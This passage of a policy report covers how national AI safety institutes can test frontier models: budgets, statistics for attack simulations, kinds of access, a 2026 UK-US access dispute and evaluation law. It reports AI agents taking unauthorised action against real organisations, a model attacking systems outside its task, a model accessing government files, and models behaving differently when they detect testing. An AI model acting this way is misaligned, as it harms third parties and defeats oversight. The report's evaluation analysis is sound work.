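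This is a problem for small institutes because, as UK AISI says in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), "the most informative evaluations may be expensive." The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that UK AISI now tests frontier models at several budgets, and that falling token prices could make larger tests more affordable. Until then, an institute that can pay for only a small budget should publish that budget next to the score, and shouldn't present a failure at 2.5 million tokens as proof that the model lacks the skill.

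Testers also need to contain agents, normally by running them in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which they can't affect other computers. NAAIMES recommends cutting off internet access unless the test requires it. UK AISI often leaves internet access on and switches off some safety filters to find out what a malicious user could do with a model. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a routine cyber test. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unauthorised action by AI agents against real people and organisations.

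If this can happen at one of the most experienced institutes, a newcomer should be wary of running similar tests with two engineers and a rented server. UK AISI had a security team watching its network. A small institute without one could still test agents offline, or leave agent testing to its partners and test how models answer questions.

### Staff and budgets

UK AISI has a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing, according to its *About* page as it stood in June 2026. Its interim director was the chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and its chief technology officer came from OpenAI. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes how four experts with a custom algorithm spent a Tuesday trying to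 get past one chatbot's safeguard against explaining how to make anthrax.

These numbers are a poor guide to what a new member needs. In an August 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, UK AISI calls itself the largest and best-funded team of its kind in the world. Its budget is at most £660,000 per technical employee, but that includes policy and operations staff and non-salary costs. It also covers research that a small institute wouldn't attempt, such as how to control a model that is working against its users.

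Counting the skills in the example above gives a better estimate of the minimum. The 500-question test needs an engineer, a researcher who understands both language models and statistics, and a specialist in the risk being tested. Graders could work for a few days at a time, so the core team is about three people, or perhaps five if the work must continue when someone resigns. This estimate covers only automated tests with existing questions.

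Costs rise quickly as the team's work expands. To test agents, the team would also need someone to build and monitor the sandbox. It would need a specialist for each new subject, because a cybersecurity expert can't judge whether an answer about growing a pathogen is correct. A government with money for ten people would probably do better to cover two risks properly than to assign one person to each of ten.

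A country could also borrow some of these staff, as Australia did from its national science agency, and the graders can come from universities or other ministries. The researcher is probably the hardest to find, because AI companies want the same people and can usually pay more.

### How many runs a claim needs

Results from UK AISI's simulated network attack show how staff and computing costs limit what an institute can claim. In the test, called The Last Ones, an agent starts with access to a small, undefended company network and must complete 32 steps to finish the attack. In May 2026 UK AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

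Ten attempts are too few to show that Mythos Preview is twice as good at this. The exact 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 26% to 88% for Mythos Preview and from about 7% to 65% for GPT-5.5, so both models could have a true rate of 45%.

Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large. If the two models were equally good, chance would divide the nine successes in 20 attempts at least as unevenly as 6 to 3 about 37% of the time (p = 0.37), far above the 5% cutoff that researchers usually use. The figure is high because nine can't divide evenly, so 6 to 3 is the most even split possible after 5 to 4. The result doesn't show that the models are equally good, because 20 attempts are too few to tell.

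To UK AISI's credit, it reports the counts and doesn't use them to rank the two models. Other results give reasons for caution. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives an earlier count of 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5 on the same attack. That is one success fewer, which would lower the p-value from 0.37 to about 0.17. On UK AISI's expert-level short tasks, the order was reversed, with GPT-5.5 at 71.4% and an earlier version of Mythos Preview at 68.6%.

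The same arithmetic applies when comparing versions of one model. The earlier Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and the newer one finished in 6. Those counts alone do not establish an improvement. UK AISI has stronger evidence of one because the newer version was also the first model to complete a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

If the true rates are 60% and 30%, Fisher's test would detect the difference only about 12% of the time with ten attempts per model. To detect it 80% of the time, an institute would need about 42 attempts per model by the standard formula, or about 49 with a correction that brings the formula closer to Fisher's test.

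The cost per attempt is uncertain. Bowley, in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, roughly estimated that each successful completion by the earlier Mythos Preview cost $2,900 to $3,500. At 3 successes in 10, that comes to about $870 to $1,050 per attempt. The table applies this range to three claims an institute might want to make, excluding staff time.

| Claim | Attempts needed | Rough computing cost |
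|---|---|---|
| The model can complete the attack | One success that a person has checked for cheating | $870–1,050 for each attempt until it succeeds |
| One model succeeds about 60% of the time and another about 30% | 42 per model, 84 in all | $73,000–88,000 |
| The model succeeds less than 5% of the time | 59 in a row without a success | $51,000–62,000 |

A small institute can show that a model has a dangerous ability, if it has one, because a single genuine success is enough. Showing that a model lacks the ability takes much more testing. After ten failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, and even 59 failures are evidence only about what the model can do with the budget and tools that the institute used.

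A single $88,000 comparison between two models would use about a tenth of one percent of UK AISI's annual budget, but at an institute with five staff it could equal one person's salary for a year. The developers may replace those models within months.

An institute can also get useful results for less money. It can record how many of the 32 steps each attempt completed, as UK AISI does, so that a failed attempt still provides information. Bowley reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 never finished the attack, but its attempts reached between 11 and 22 steps, averaging 15.6. Partners can divide the attempts among themselves, as long as they use exactly the same settings. A team can also run many short tasks first and save the long simulation for models that do well on them, which is close to what the French institute recommends.

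A country that can't do any of this should publish the count with its interval and make no comparison. A result such as "six of ten, so probably between a quarter and nine-tenths" is imprecise, but partners can add their own results to it. If they receive only an unsupported ranking, they will have to repeat the test.

### Capacity and participation in 24 countries

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) offers some evidence on whether only countries with strong research take part in international work, as the demands of testing might suggest. It rates 24 countries on 22 indicators, each on a five-step scale, and treats the top two steps as "relatively stable arrangements".

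Eleven of the 24 countries reached that level for safety research and risk modelling. Fewer than 40%, so at most nine, did so for red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), tests of whole systems and safety audits. Fourteen reached it for participation in international mechanisms. Since only 11 have stable research arrangements, between 3 and 13 of those 14 participate without them, depending on how far the two groups overlap.

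A country can participate without a stable research base, but the kind of participation matters. To reach the second-highest step, a country must work on AI through a body such as the UN or the OECD and be a participating member of the international standards committee on AI. It must also do one more thing, such as hosting a conference, so a country can be among the 14 without having tested a model.

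The sample also includes only eight of the Network's members, since Kenya is missing and the EU is not a country. At least six of the 14 countries are therefore outside the Network. These could include all the countries that participate without stable research, so the figures don't show that any Network member lacks research capacity. The sample also leaves out the member that would be most useful for studying how a country with fewer resources takes part, which is Kenya.

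Capacity and participation are also hard to compare because the World Internet Conference partly measures them with the same evidence. Joint evaluations count towards participation, but they also appear in the indicators for safety research and for benchmarks, so a country that joins one exercise can score higher on both capacity and participation. This overlap doesn't affect the figure of 11, because joint evaluations can lift a country only to the second-lowest step for research, and the higher steps require things such as a national research body and published reports. For benchmarks, however, a joint evaluation can help a country reach the second-highest step, so a link between that indicator and participation would partly come from counting the same evidence twice.

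The red-teaming indicator has a different weakness in that it counts tests published by any domestic institution, including companies. A country with a large AI developer could therefore score well even if its government, which would have to contribute to the Network, had no one able to run such a test.

The World Internet Conference is based in Beijing, and its writing group came from Chinese institutions, though one of the two co-leads, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is at the University of Cambridge. China is among the countries assessed. The published rules for each step reduce the room for favouritism, and the group declined to rank countries overall. But the group relied on public information up to 31 August 2026 and recorded "no" whenever it found no evidence. This probably underrates countries that publish little, such as those whose security agencies do the testing.

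Even so, it is plausible that more countries have stable arrangements for attending international bodies and setting standards than for testing AI systems. The World Internet Conference attributes the uneven progress in research and red teaming to their dependence on specialist teams, tools and sustained investment. A government can join a committee within months, but it will usually take longer to find researchers, engineers and subject specialists, who will also need a model to test.

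## Access to frontier models and who grants it

The companies behind most leading models keep the trained parameters on their own servers and decide who may use a model, when, and with which protections in place. Even a well-staffed institute may therefore be unable to answer its government's question if it lacks the kind of access the question requires.

### Kinds of access and what they can show

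The table lists six kinds of access, in ascending order of how much the developer gives up.

| Access | What the evaluator gets | What the evaluator can conclude | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The product on sale, through a website or a paid connection | What an ordinary customer can get the product to do | What the model could do without the filters around it |
| Pre-release access | A connection to the model before launch | Whether it has a problem that the company could still fix in time | Whether the version on sale behaves the same, if the company changed it after the test |
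| Safeguards switched off | The model without some or all of its filters | What the model itself can do or tends to do | How well the filters protect the product on sale |
| Internal documents and reasoning records | The company's own test reports, and the full text a model writes before it answers | Whether the company's claims match its evidence, and part of the reason for an answer | Whether the documents are complete and the written reasoning is faithful |
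| Model weights | The parameters, on the evaluator's own computers | How the model behaves after further training, and what happens inside it | How the developer's filters and account checks perform |
| Staff-like access on site | A desk and an account inside the company | Whether staff follow the company's procedures, and what its internal models do | Whatever the company keeps from the evaluator's team |

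A country doesn't have to obtain these kinds of access in order. Any institute can download the weights of an open-weight model but may never see the developer's internal documents. An institute can also get access to a closed model weeks before launch but have to test it with every filter on.

If an institute asks a commercial chatbot 500 questions about software flaws and the chatbot refuses to answer 200, the institute can report that customers will often be refused, but not that the model lacks the knowledge, because a filter may have blocked some questions before they reached the model. The developer can also change the model without changing the product's name, so the same test a month later may measure a different model.

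Filters distort tests of long tasks even more. UK AISI's simulated network attack has 32 steps. Without a filter, a model might finish it in 60% of attempts. If a filter has a 10% chance of flagging each step as hacking, independently of the other steps, and ends the attempt when it does, the chance of passing all 32 steps is 0.9 to the power of 32, or about 3.4%. The model would then finish about 2% of attempts, and an institute that ran ten would most likely see no success. It might conclude that the model was harmless, even though the filter caused most of the failures.

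UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, before its public release, as ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* confirms. For some of the work, OpenAI switched off its cyber classifiers, separate programs that look for hacking and block it. In a simulation, the model sometimes attacked systems outside its assigned task without being asked, and did so more often than an earlier OpenAI model. If the classifiers had been on, they might have stopped the attack at an early step, and the testers would have learned little about what the model would do next. An institute with access only to the public product could hardly have produced this finding, however skilled its staff.

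The finding applies to the model alone. To learn what a customer can do with the product, testers would have to run the same simulation with the classifiers on. A developer that wants a fair report has a reason to allow both tests, and the institute should publish which protections were active in each.

Access to a model's reasoning can change how a tester interprets a result. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers often show customers only a summary. If a model refuses to attack a hospital's network and notes in its reasoning that the hospital looks like a test, the refusal is weak evidence of how it would behave in real use. The absence of such a remark doesn't prove that the model took the scenario as real, because the written reasoning may leave out what actually led to the answer. Internal documents let an auditor compare a company's public claims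 with its own test results, but they may also be incomplete, because the company chooses which ones to hand over.

An institute that has a model's weights can train the model further to test how easily someone could remove its refusals. It can also study the calculations inside the model, and no one can withdraw the model halfway through the project. Developers of closed models have good reason to refuse to share the weights, since a thief who copied the file would have the product. A country that asked for them would need computer security at least as good as the company's.

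Some questions concern the company more than the model. Developers use new models internally before they release them, and outsiders may not know that they exist. An evaluator with a staff account could test these models, read incident reports and ask engineers whether anyone follows the written procedure. But the company decides whether to grant the account, and it may not let the evaluator take the best evidence off its premises.

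### Agreements between companies and institutes

The EU can demand access to some models by law, but in most member countries of the Network, pre-release access comes from voluntary agreements between a company and an institute. OpenAI has such agreements with the American, British, Japanese and, since June 2026, South Korean institutes.

By June 2026, South Korea had been a member of the Network for about 19 months and had worked on the joint exercises. That record may have helped, though OpenAI had no duty to reward it. Membership alone does not bring an agreement. Kenya joined on the same day as South Korea and also contributed to the exercises, but it isn't among the four.

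Companies benefit from giving government institutes access to their models. Government testers may know things about weapons or cyberattacks that a company's own staff are not allowed to know, and customers will probably trust an outside institute's report more than the company's own. Each additional institute adds less of these benefits and creates another place from which a model or a sensitive finding could leak. A country that wants the fifth or sixth agreement will therefore probably have to offer something that the first four don't, such as native speakers of a language in which the safeguards are weak, or specialists in a risk that the other institutes don't cover. A large market would also help, but a small country can do little to get one.

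The terms of an agreement matter more than whether one exists. A government should settle which models it covers and how early testing starts before release. It should also ask which filters the company will switch off, whether testers will see the model's full reasoning, and what they may publish or share with other members of the Network. If the agreement leaves these terms to the company, testers might get only a few days with the finished product.

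Even a detailed agreement leaves one problem unsolved, which is that the company's own government may object. Britain met this problem in September 2026.

### The British access dispute of 2026

The US government had restricted foreign use of American models before the dispute with Britain began. Earlier in the year, it blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard. This probably happened in the second week of June, because WGAU Radio (2026), covering the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June, mentions a Trump administration directive from the week before that overshadowed the talks on AI. That directive was most likely the same measure.

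A restriction by nationality is stricter than one by location. Read literally, it would exclude even a British tester in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It is unclear how long the block lasted or whether it made exceptions for allied governments.

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only, and UK AISI was not among them. According to ITPro, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations, and similar American organisations did get access. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes Anthropic's announcement that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". The company added that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners, including international ones.

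Anthropic did not explain why it had left out UK AISI. ITPro reports that the Financial Times, citing British officials, suggested the decision was part of a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies, but this is one side's interpretation. Anthropic's remark about coordinating with the US government suggests that officials had some say in who received the model, but it doesn't establish that they ordered the company to exclude UK AISI.

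On 22 September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham met President Trump in New York. Burnham used his visit to the UN General Assembly to propose a leading role for UK AISI in AI safety. The same day, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a reprinted Reuters story, attributes the report to a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. Politico said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The official said Washington wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier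 model that comes out".

A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg on 25 September, but no one has confirmed it under their own name. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not reply. In its public statement, the British government neither confirmed nor denied the request, and said UK AISI continued to work closely with the US government and both companies.

It is also unclear how new the policy was. Bloomberg calls it a change, but the American official presented it as established practice. The official could be right even though UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release, because American testers could have finished with Astra first. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request so far. ITPro interpreted the request as covering the three models released on 22 September, but there is no public confirmation of whether UK AISI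 tested them before launch.

The White House reportedly asked for American testers to go first, and the effect on UK AISI depends on the timetable. If the American tests take a week and the launch is a month away, UK AISI loses little. But if the company launches as soon as the American review ends, UK AISI can test the product only after it goes on sale, too late for the company to fix any flaws before customers use it.

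The American reasoning makes some sense for cyber capabilities, because a model that finds software flaws could help US agencies repair their systems before anyone else has the same tool. The danger of letting an allied government test the model shortly before its public release is less clear, unless Washington expects a leak. Other countries also bear some of the risk. According to Business Standard, Australia's prime minister disclosed in the week of Politico's report that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website. Australia would have had an interest in testing that model beforehand.

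In a letter published in September, UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, that Anthropic had made clear when it released Mythos 5.1 that no organisation outside the United States had access. He added that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release and was in daily conversation with companies, including Anthropic. Britain had therefore lost access to at least one important model, but not to every model.

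In October, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name the others, The Indian Express notes. Google was not one of the two companies in the reported request, so the testing of its model does not show that the dispute with Washington was over. Narayan also said he was "very confident" that Britain's talks would allow it to test the latest models, but warned that any country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

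Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI when it released the model, and nobody has publicly confirmed that the institute received it later. Anthropic wrote in September that it hoped to extend access abroad, and Narayan's phrase "latest generation of models" could include Mythos 5.1, but neither statement is proof that the institute got it.

UK AISI is the best-funded institute of its kind, but it still lost access to a model within a few months of routine cooperation with the developer. Better staff or more computing power would not have prevented that. A smaller country that signs an agreement may also lose access from one model to the next, so it should give its testers some work that doesn't depend on a company's consent.

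### What a country can test without an agreement

An institute can test open-weight models without anyone's permission, but in July 2026 UK AISI estimated that two leading ones were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks.

The institute estimates that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lag of four to seven months means task length differs by a factor of roughly 1.8 to 2.8. If an open-weight model can reliably do tasks that take a human expert two hours, the best closed model could do tasks that take about 3.6 to 5.6 hours. This difference matters, but the open-weight model is still worth testing.

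For some purposes, an open-weight model is the better one to test. A computer emergency team wants to know what criminals can do, and criminals can download an open-weight model, remove its refusals and run it without any filter. A closed model may be more capable, but its developer can watch for misuse and suspend accounts. A national threat assessment that covered only open-weight models would miss the most advanced abilities, but it would cover those hardest to take away from an attacker.

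A country can also use the lag between closed and downloadable models to forecast new risks. When UK AISI reports that a closed model has completed a new kind of attack, an institute elsewhere can expect a downloadable model to do the same in about four to seven months. In the meantime, it can prepare its own test and warn hospitals or power companies.

This forecast would be fragile. It relies on two models and one type of task, and a lag in cyber skills is weak evidence about any lag in biology. GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5.1 both came out after July, so the gap may have widened since then. Developers of open-weight models could also withhold the weights of their next ones.

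More fundamentally, an open-weight model can stand in for a closed model's abilities much better than for its behaviour. The Astra finding concerned what one model did without being asked. An open-weight model that reaches the same level of skill half a year later will have been trained differently and may attack more or fewer targets outside its task, so testing it would not answer an institute's question about Astra.

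A country without an agreement can also test closed models once they are on sale, which may be all the access it needs for questions about local users. If the Kenyan institute wants to know whether a chatbot still refuses harmful requests when they are written in Swahili, it should test the product with its filters on, because that is how Kenyans use it. This requires a paid account and graders' time.

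An institute should still contact the developer before it begins testing. Otherwise the developer may suspend its account, because thousands of questions about hacking look the same whether they come from a government or a criminal. Some models are not on general sale. In September, an institute outside the United States could not obtain Mythos 5.1 even as a paying customer, so it lacked even the lowest kind of access in the table.

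A country without access agreements can still take part in joint work. The Network's first two joint exercises used only open-weight models, so such a country could have done everything Singapore did in them. It could not have examined models before their release, though, and would have to rely on whatever its partners chose to share about them.

### The Paris call for AI safety and security

On 9 November 2026, governments and AI companies made a joint commitment that touches on access. President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about fifty political leaders, company heads and researchers, in person and by video. The Élysée published the resulting declaration in *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and Government.nl reproduced it in *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

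The signatories made commitments in three areas:

- Evaluation: They will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They will publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository, which could hold testing protocols, benchmarking tools and results.
- Responsibility: Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They will also have mechanisms to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Governments recognise that the law must clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, including across borders.
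- Information sharing: Governments, companies and researchers will work on early warning and on reporting serious cyber incidents and losses of control over AI. Governments will offer confidential channels for whistleblowers.

The declaration's part on access is weak. Developers commit to support evaluation by "qualified independent evaluators", but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The declaration doesn't specify who is qualified or who decides. It sets no minimum period of access before release and doesn't mention switching off safeguards.

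Anthropic signed the declaration. Even if it had signed before September, it could have withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI under this wording without clearly breaking its word, because it had given access to American organisations and could have called its coordination with Washington an existing arrangement. The phrase about existing arrangements probably favours institutes that already have agreements. If a government without one cites the declaration when it asks for access, a company can cite the same sentence to refuse.

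The promise to publish may help newcomers more. An institute without access could use the repository to learn which tests others had run, the settings they used and the results they got. It could then repeat the tests on an open-weight model. The signatories also recognise that the Network can help make evaluation methods and results "more comparable and accessible to countries across different regions". Norway and Bahrain signed without being members of the Network. How much the repository contains will depend on what governments and companies classify as sensitive, and they are most likely to withhold findings about dangerous capabilities.

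The shutdown commitment shows why the highest levels of access matter. A developer can say it is able to stop a model during training, but an outsider with a customer account cannot check this. An auditor would need internal documents or on-site access, and the declaration provides for neither. Developers do commit to work towards independent oversight in their own governance, but it is unclear whether a foreign institute could take part.

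Official lists of the signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. The Dutch government's list, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one company, Sakana AI, that is on the Canadian list.

The Dutch list may show which countries attended rather than which signed. Its nine countries are exactly France and the eight others whose leaders took part, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said his government had decided not to sign because it did not want to prejudge any particular approach at this stage, the Arabic-language news site El Balad reports, but Global News counts Japan among the endorsers. Downing Street confirmed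 that Burnham had taken part, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), but this does not establish that Britain signed. The declaration remains open to new endorsements, so Britain and Sierra Leone may have joined after Canada published its list. Only the six countries on both lists seem certain to have signed.

Japan's institute has an agreement with OpenAI. The country's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told the meeting that Japan would deepen cooperation with other countries on risk assessment and information exchange, and that it planned to host an international AI summit. If Japan did not sign this text, then a government can apparently have access to models and good relations with developers and partners without signing.

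The declaration is not binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the Centre for Law, Technology and Society at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against its contents but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French AI safety group CeSIA also thinks the declaration lacks means of enforcement. The signatories agreed on no shared limits for risk, and Libnanews reports that the French presidency announced no timetable or sanctions. A public promise still has some value, because journalists and legislators can ask a company why it turned down a qualified evaluator. But the company can answer that the evaluation was not "appropriate", and the text gives them no basis for disputing that.

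BetaKit notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. The American absence probably matters most for access. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but his government did not commit to letting other countries test American models. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that the White House reportedly asked to hold their models back, did sign.

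## Legal powers and the protection of sensitive results

A company can refuse to let an institute test its model, or allow the test and ignore the result. A law can prevent both, but the members' history suggests that a government can join the Network before passing one. The European Union became a founding member in November 2024, but its powers to test models and fine their developers took effect only in August 2026. South Korea joined on the same day, fourteen months before its AI law came into force. By the time the Korean law took effect, the Network had finished all three joint testing exercises.

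Legal powers matter more for what happens after a test. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) draws on political theory, in which accountability requires information about someone's conduct, a body that can make them justify it, and the power to impose consequences. An evaluation supplies only the information. If a test shows that a chatbot helps users attack water systems, an institute without powers can only tell the developer, publish the finding and hope for a fix.

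### Evaluation law in twenty jurisdictions

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines how often governments have such powers. It covers nineteen countries and territories, plus the EU, where no locally based company has trained a model at the frontier. The paper sets that threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs during training. France and Canada qualify because outside estimates put their best-known developers, Mistral AI and Cohere, below the threshold. The sample includes every member of the Network except the United States.

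Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and ministry guidance. They kept documents that define general-purpose AI or respond to risks specific to it, and recorded each relevant section as a "provision". If they completed a search and found nothing on a subject, they recorded the absence as a finding. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction. The final dataset has 382 provisions from 101 documents.

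Of the provisions reviewed, 136 in sixteen jurisdictions deal with evaluation or verification, but only six are binding law. Two of the six set up evaluation bodies without requiring any evaluation. A third covers AI in Brazilian courts, and a fourth has the EU's AI Office assess certain systems before they go on the market. Schwab and colleagues classify the remaining two, one from the EU and one from South Korea, as duties on the model's developer.

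Ninety of the 136 provisions let organisations assess themselves, and thirty allow for an independent assessor. Most provisions specify a type of test but no pass mark. A company could therefore comply with many of them by testing its own model and deciding whether the result was good enough.

Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have an evaluation body: the EU, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, France, Germany, India and Switzerland. Only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds, so the other seven Network members on this list take part through bodies that can't order a developer to change anything. Kenya, also a member, is not on the list. Schwab and colleagues recorded only bodies named in the documents they examined, so a Kenyan office could be doing this work without appearing in the data.

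The mapping probably understates what governments can do in practice. Schwab and colleagues left out national security law, some of which is secret, and voluntary commitments by companies. They also recorded each body's formal powers without checking whether it had the staff to use them. They built their categories partly from the EU's AI Act, which they acknowledge helps explain why the EU covers those categories best. None of this casts much doubt on the main result, because the institutes in question do depend on companies' consent.

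### South Korea's duty on developers

Schwab and colleagues say in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but in their chapter on evaluation they cite Article 30 of South Korea's AI Framework Act as such a duty.

The Korean law mostly supports the abstract. In the official English version from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), Article 30 is headed "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness". It says the minister may support companies that seek certification voluntarily, according to *A Blueprint for AI Governance*, from the legal publisher Chambers. *Korea's New AI Law*, from ECIPE, reports that providers of "high-impact" AI should also "endeavour" to obtain inspection and certification in advance. It cites this passage as Article 31, probably from an earlier numbering. A company can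 meet a duty to endeavour by making a reasonable attempt, even if nobody ever tests its product.

Article 30 also covers the wrong systems for frontier testing. The *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (CSET translation, 2025) defines high-impact AI largely by where people use it, in areas that include drinking water, medical devices and loan decisions. A simple program that scores loan applicants could qualify, while a far more capable model with no use in a listed area would not.

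Article 32 requires developers of powerful models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and to set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents. They must then submit the results to the minister, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) explains. The duty applies only if training used at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the system uses state-of-the-art technology, and its risks could broadly and seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights.

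A developer can hardly assess the risks of such a system without testing it, so Article 32 probably leads to some evaluation. But the developer does the assessment, and the article gives the government no right to run tests. South Korea requires developers to assess risk and report on it, which goes further than Britain or Japan, but it lacks the EU's power to test a model against the developer's wishes.

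The law also covers foreign companies whose AI activity affects South Korea's market or users, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. Large foreign providers must appoint a local representative whom the ministry can contact. Covering foreign companies matters because, in early 2026, no Korean model had reached the computing threshold, and probably only a few American ones had.

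The minister can order a company to correct or suspend a violation, but the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. A large American developer would care much more about a suspension order than about the fine. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and the Ministry of Science and ICT promised a grace period of at least one year before imposing any fines, so a fine before late January 2027 is unlikely.

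South Korea's Act establishes an AI safety institute in Article 12 but gives these powers to the minister, who receives the reports and issues the orders. A country that copies this arrangement could keep its testers out of enforcement altogether.

### How the EU can compel a test

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, a sequence of powers over companies that provide general-purpose models:

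1. The company must first test its own model. Article 55 requires this, including adversarial testing (red teaming), if the model carries "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk above 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, though a company can argue that its model is an exception.
2. The Commission can demand the company's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. Under Article 91, it must state the purpose of the request and set a deadline.
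3. If the documents aren't enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. Article 92 allows the Commission to demand access through a software connection or other technical means, including the source code, and to appoint independent experts to run the tests.
4. If the evaluation raises serious and well-founded concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce it. Article 93 also allows the Commission to restrict the model's sale, withdraw it from the market or recall it.
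5. The Commission can fine a company that breaks the rules, gives misleading information, refuses access or ignores a required measure. Article 101 sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. The company can respond to the Commission's preliminary findings before any fine, and can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

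A model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would be presumed to carry systemic risk in the EU but would fall outside South Korea's Article 32. If the two tested such a model together as members of the Network, only the EU could use its own law to act on the result.

It is unclear how much the Commission has used these powers since August 2026. It can ask a company for documents without announcing it, so the first steps could already be under way. Schwab and colleagues closed their dataset three days before the powers took effect, and they studied the content of laws rather than their use. They also discuss policy writer Anton Leicht's argument that enforcing the Act against frontier developers is politically fragile. If he is right, the Commission might hesitate to withdraw a popular American model even if a test justified it.

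The powers have other limits. Article 55 doesn't require an outside tester, so the company's own evaluation may be the only one unless the Commission intervenes. The most detailed testing instructions are in a code of practice, which binds only the companies that sign it. A right of access also doesn't guarantee an informative test. Rost notes that recent models can detect an evaluation and behave differently during it, and even access to the weights and training logs doesn't solve this problem.

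The Commission's powers also depend on whether a model is on the EU market. Anthropic had not offered Claude Mythos 5.1 to European customers in September, so the Commission probably had no basis for demanding access until the model went on sale there. A law like the EU's therefore does little to help a country that wants to test models before their release.

It would be weaker still in a small country. A developer has good reason to comply with a demand from the EU, because it could lose hundreds of millions of customers by refusing. If a country of five million people made the same demand, the developer might prefer to leave its market.

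### Testing by consent in Britain and Japan

UK AISI tests the models that companies choose to submit. It has no statutory mandate, as Schwab and colleagues point out, and can't compel a developer to change a model because of what a test found. Japan's institute also works by agreement.

Negotiated access lets testing start quickly, because no parliament has to pass a law or define a frontier model. An institute can also negotiate for access that a statute may not mention, as UK AISI did when it tested GPT-6 Astra without its cyber classifiers. Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows access by "technical means" but doesn't expressly give the Commission a right to a version without safeguards.

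The company can stop cooperating, as Britain learned when Anthropic left it out of the Mythos 5.1 tests. The company can also choose which models to submit, so a series of good results may show only that it held back the worrying ones. A government can't challenge either decision in court.

Japan has added some pressure through government purchasing. Its 2026 guideline on buying generative AI uses checklists that require suppliers to test their systems before release and again after a major update. The guideline isn't a law and covers only suppliers to the government, but a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies read ministry guidance as "obey". Copying the text probably wouldn't have the same effect in a country where companies treat guidance as optional.

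The table compares the four arrangements.

| Jurisdiction | Who tests the model | If the company refuses | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | The company, and the AI Office if it chooses | The Commission can impose a fine | The Commission can require changes or withdraw the model |
| South Korea | The company assesses its own risks and reports to the minister | The minister can issue an order, backed by a small fine | The minister can order a correction or suspension if the company has broken the Act |
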